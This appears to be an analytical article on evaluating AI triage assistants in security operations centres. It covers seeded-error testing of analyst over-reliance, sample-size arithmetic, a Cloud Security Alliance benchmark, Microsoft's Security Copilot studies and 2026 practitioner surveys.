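The SOC should leave most of the AI's output unchanged but plant some mistakes in it, known as seeded errors. These must include both harmless alerts labelled "malicious" and attacks labelled "harmless", so that an analyst can't catch them all by escalating everything. Each wrong verdict also needs a plausible reason attached, since the AI's real mistakes come with one.

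A realistic base rate is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier queue with 1% malicious alerts, the AI wrongly clears three attacks in 10,000 alerts. An analyst who handles 60 alerts a shift would see such a mistake about once every 11 weeks. A half-day session with many attacks produces results sooner, but people catch a larger share of attacks when attacks are common.

A compromise is to run the test inside the normal queue for about 12 weeks. Each week, every analyst receives two replayed attacks among about 300 ordinary alerts, one with a wrong AI clearance and one with no AI output. One wrong clearance a week is still about 11 times the natural rate, but analysts can't expect one every hour. Dismissing a replayed attack does no damage.

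The results should show response delay alongside the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless alerts escalated, each with and without the AI. Before the test starts, the SOC should write down how many extra missed attacks it would accept for a given time saving, because it could easily accept too many once it knows how much time the AI saves.

The SOC should repeat the test after a few months. By then, analysts may have learned to use the assistant well or stopped checking its recommendations, and the vendor may have replaced the model.

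### How many analysts it takes

Suppose each analyst gets one seeded error, an attack the AI has cleared. The usual standard is 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means the test will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five, and will report a difference that doesn't exist one time in 20. If *p* is the share of analysts without AI who miss the attack and *q* is the share who miss it after seeing the wrong clearance, then

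*analysts per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)².*

The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Microsoft's phishing trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found miss rates of 17% and 46%. With those rates, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.141 + 0.248) ÷ 0.084, or about 36 observations per group.

| Missed without AI | Missed after a wrong clearance | Analysts per group |
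|---|---|---|
| 17% | 46% | 36 |
| 17% | 32% | 125 |
| 17% | 27% | 265 |
| 17% | 23% | 690 |

The number rises so fast because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Other versions of the formula give slightly higher figures, about 40 in the first row. A rise from 17% to 23% would mean that analysts miss about a third more of the attacks that the AI wrongly clears, which many SOCs would want to know. A test with 36 analysts per group would detect that rise only about one time in ten.

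A finding of "no significant difference in accuracy" in a small trial is very weak evidence of safety. Showing that the AI raises the miss rate by no more than three percentage points takes about 2,500 analysts per group, even if the true increase is zero.

Giving each analyst several seeded errors reduces the number of people needed, though by less than it seems. A careless analyst will tend to miss many of them and a careful one few, so the second error partly repeats what the first one showed. If *r* is the correlation between one analyst's results, then *m* errors are worth

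*m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumption, five errors are worth about 2.8.

| Seeded errors per analyst | Analysts per group to detect 17% to 46% | Analysts per group to detect 17% to 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 690 |
| 5 | 13 | 250 |
| 10 | 10 | 195 |
| No limit | 7 | 140 |

If the errors were fully independent, five per analyst would cut 690 to about 140. With this correlation, no number of errors can get below that. (The formula is also rough for groups as small as those in the middle column.)

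The dependence can be much stronger in records from live operations. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, reports a standard error of 0.075 for one comparison after allowing for similarities between related cases. Treating every case as independent would have given 0.004. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, the smaller figure overstates the amount of information in the data several hundred times.

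A SOC should also spread its seeded errors over many different alerts. If every analyst sees the same five errors, one very convincing fake can raise everybody's miss rate, and the result may apply only to that fake.

In the 12-week test, 12 analysts would judge 144 attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared and 144 without AI. Comparing each analyst's results with and without AI removes much of the difference between careful and careless people. At best, the smallest rise the test could detect is from 17% to about 31%. That is enough to discover a serious problem, but to detect a smaller one, a vendor or managed provider would need to combine results from many SOCs.

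### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) is a benchmark of Dropzone AI's investigation agent. In July and August 2025, the Alliance, a non-profit organisation, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to investigate with the agent or by hand. This random assignment is the study's main strength. Dropzone supported the project, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

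Each person handled two simulated alerts. One concerned access to an Amazon storage bucket and the other failed logins to Microsoft's Entra service. Participants had to decide whether the case required further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives these results:

| Alert | Correct with AI | Correct by hand | Speed gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | 97% | 68% | 45% |
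| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 61% |

The Alliance's headline, "22–29% more accurate", therefore refers to percentage points. Its press release gives the gain as 22 points for the first alert and 29 for the second, the reverse of the table. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual accuracies as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and four points. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they match the headline. With about 74 people in each group, gains of 22 and 29 points are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gain of four points easily could be.

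The benchmark is good evidence that people unfamiliar with the agent can investigate some alerts faster and better with it. It is much weaker evidence about triage, because both alerts had already been escalated and the study focused on cases where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. Most alerts in an ordinary queue are harmless, and the benchmark didn't test how quickly or accurately people dismiss those.

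The Alliance also doesn't mention planting errors in the AI's recommendations, so the results can't show whether analysts agreed with the AI out of good judgement or without checking. Having the AI wrongly clear one alert per participant would have been enough to detect a rise in misses from 17% to about 37%.

Virtualization Review treats the participants' confidence as evidence against over-reliance, because both groups averaged 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. But the people working by hand made far more mistakes, so confidence was evidently a poor guide to accuracy here and can't show whether anyone checked the agent's work.

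The claim about fatigue is weaker still. The Alliance scored each investigation against seven steps that experts would expect, with no partial credit. From the first alert to the second, the score fell 29% for analysts working by hand and 16% for those using the agent. Two alerts are much less work than a normal shift, and they involved different systems. If everyone took them in the same order, as the comparison implies, the score may have fallen because the second was harder to document. The scoring method is still worth copying, since a SOC could list the expected steps for its own common alerts and see which ones analysts skip.

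Report length is a poor substitute for that score, because an AI can write a lot of text. The results for length were also mixed. People with the agent wrote 7% more about their steps in the second case but 14% less in their conclusions, although the press release says they maintained or slightly increased their level of detail.

The marketing made still stronger claims. The Alliance found that 94% of the agent's users viewed AI more positively afterwards, although their attitude had already averaged 8.3 out of 10 beforehand. The page for Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* presented this as "94% of skeptical SOC analysts became AI advocates".

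### Microsoft's studies of live operations

Records from working SOCs show how analysts perform outside an artificial setting. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's AI assistant, Security Copilot, with 88 matched organisations that had not, using data on 95,522 incidents. There was no significant effect in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month the average time to resolve an incident was 30.13% lower with AI.

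In this observational comparison, the organisations decided for themselves whether to adopt the AI. An organisation that buys an assistant may also hire analysts and fix its noisiest detection rules in the same quarter. Matching makes the groups more alike in whatever the researchers can measure, and comparing each organisation with its own past removes lasting differences between organisations, but neither removes the effect of other improvements made at the same time. All three researchers work for Microsoft, but they state this limit clearly and describe the result as an association.

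The result may also be due to chance. The p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no saving to one much larger than 30%. The researchers looked at three months, which gave them three chances to find a significant result. However, a delay of two months is plausible if people need time to learn the tool, and the estimate held up in several other analyses of the data.

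The study included only incidents closed within 12 hours. A limit like this keeps forgotten tickets from distorting the average, but the AI can affect which incidents are counted. If it cuts a 14-hour incident to 11 hours, that incident enters the data and makes the AI look slower. If a misleading AI report stretches a 10-hour incident to 13, the incident drops out and the AI looks faster. Time to resolve also doesn't measure whether analysts resolved the incidents correctly.

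In the 2025 study, Bono and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring accuracy by counting reopened incidents, since closing a case too soon can force someone to reopen it. AI adoption was associated with 68.44% fewer reopenings in the data the researchers had filtered. In the unfiltered data, the reduction was 18.90% and not statistically significant, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on which incidents are included. Counting reopenings also misses attacks that an analyst wrongly dismissed and nobody noticed.

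The same study found 22.88% fewer alerts per incident among adopters. This could mean that analysts stopped attacks earlier, or that adopters had also tuned their detection rules. Analysts classified alerts about possible data leaks 18.38% faster, but only when the alerts were true positives. In a queue where most alerts are harmless, that would save little time overall.

These studies suggest that the time savings seen in trials also occur in ordinary work, over months and across many organisations. They don't establish how much of the difference the AI caused. A Microsoft brochure presents the difference as an effect of the AI, stating that organisations using Security Copilot "report a 30% reduction" in time to resolution. The researchers calculated an average difference from the organisations' records; the organisations themselves didn't report a reduction.

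### What the 2026 surveys found

Surveys of practitioners show widespread use of AI but much less enthusiasm for it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey of 444 people. Of these, 79% said their SOC used AI, but only 36% said it was part of a defined workflow, while 43% used it outside one. More than half of the SOCs with AI therefore had no agreed place for it in an investigation. The most common approach was to use a vendor's tools without customising them (38%).

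*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a different group, 536 security and IT staff, of whom only 10% were SOC analysts. Of all respondents, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Active use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78% over the same period. People who depend on a tool every day see more of its faults, so the rise in reported shortcomings doesn't mean that the tools got worse.

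About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, including 9% who said it had happened more than 20 times. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often they used the tools. Twenty errors in a year would be an excellent record for a tool consulted 100 times a day. The 32% who answered "never" may have had a very good tool, or they may not have checked its output.

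Many organisations couldn't tell how accurate their AI was. Only 25% tracked recall and 17% tracked the false-positive rate, while 45% tracked savings of time and cost. A more promising method, used by 41%, was to run AI analyses in parallel with their older systems, which at least produces disagreements that someone can investigate.

The least favourable figures come from the 2026 maturity report by SOC-CMM, the organisation behind the assessment framework mentioned earlier. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% of roughly 200 SOCs said AI had delivered excellent value, and 19% said good value. The other 71% chose "some value" or "none". That combined figure doesn't show how many SOCs were dissatisfied, because one that gets some value from a cheap tool may be quite content.

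The article blames separate AI tools that share no information with each other. Conifers, which contributed the article, sells a platform that connects such tools. The explanation may be right, but the survey figures cited in the article don't test it.

Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% of 500 security professionals saw positive outcomes from AI, based on a survey that the research firm Omdia conducted for Rapid7, a security vendor. This seems to contradict the findings above, but someone who gets only "some value" from AI could truthfully report a positive outcome. The two surveys' results may differ more because of their questions and respondents than because of how well the AI worked.

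### Why faster work can bring modest value

People can be right that AI makes them faster and still see little value in it. In Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), administrators given the assistant correctly perceived that it made them faster and more accurate. In a separate survey, reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), 67% of respondents said AI helped resolve alerts faster, but only 44% called AI alone highly effective at reducing threats.

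Part of the gap between trial results and incident times arises because the assistant speeds up only some of the work. Suppose it takes four hours to deal with a stolen account, and the analyst spends 30 minutes of that investigating. The rest is spent waiting for the user to answer, another team to reset access and a manager to approve a change. An assistant that halves the investigation time has a 50% gain in a trial, but shortens the incident by only 15 minutes, or about 6%. The Hacker News describes this pattern, in which individual tasks get faster but handoffs between teams take as long as before.

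Trials also measure only the cases in which people use the AI. If an assistant halves the time spent on alerts that make up 30% of a team's working time, the team saves 15% overall. Correcting poor reports, maintaining connections to other systems and training staff reduce that saving, and the team still has to pay for the licence. However, waits can fall by a much larger percentage if the team is close to capacity, as in the earlier queue example.

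Many deployments are also at an early stage. In Bromiley's survey, 21% of those using AI were still experimenting and 33% had deployed it without making it essential. If the two-month delay in Microsoft's first live study is real, some of these teams may not have seen the benefit yet.

Other teams may benefit in ways that aren't visible in their figures. SOCs most often report the number of incidents handled, a metric that 70% of Crowley's respondents named. Suppose a team handles 40 incidents a month both before and after buying an assistant, but now has time to investigate each one properly. The count doesn't reflect that improvement. If the team instead accepts every AI verdict and misses two attacks, the count falls to 38, as if there had been fewer attacks that month.

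To find out which of these explanations applies, a SOC can track alerts handled with and without AI past the analyst's decision, recording how long it takes until someone contains the attack and which team holds the case at each stage. If the time the AI saves is lost while cases wait for another team, a faster assistant won't help much, and the money would be better spent on that team.
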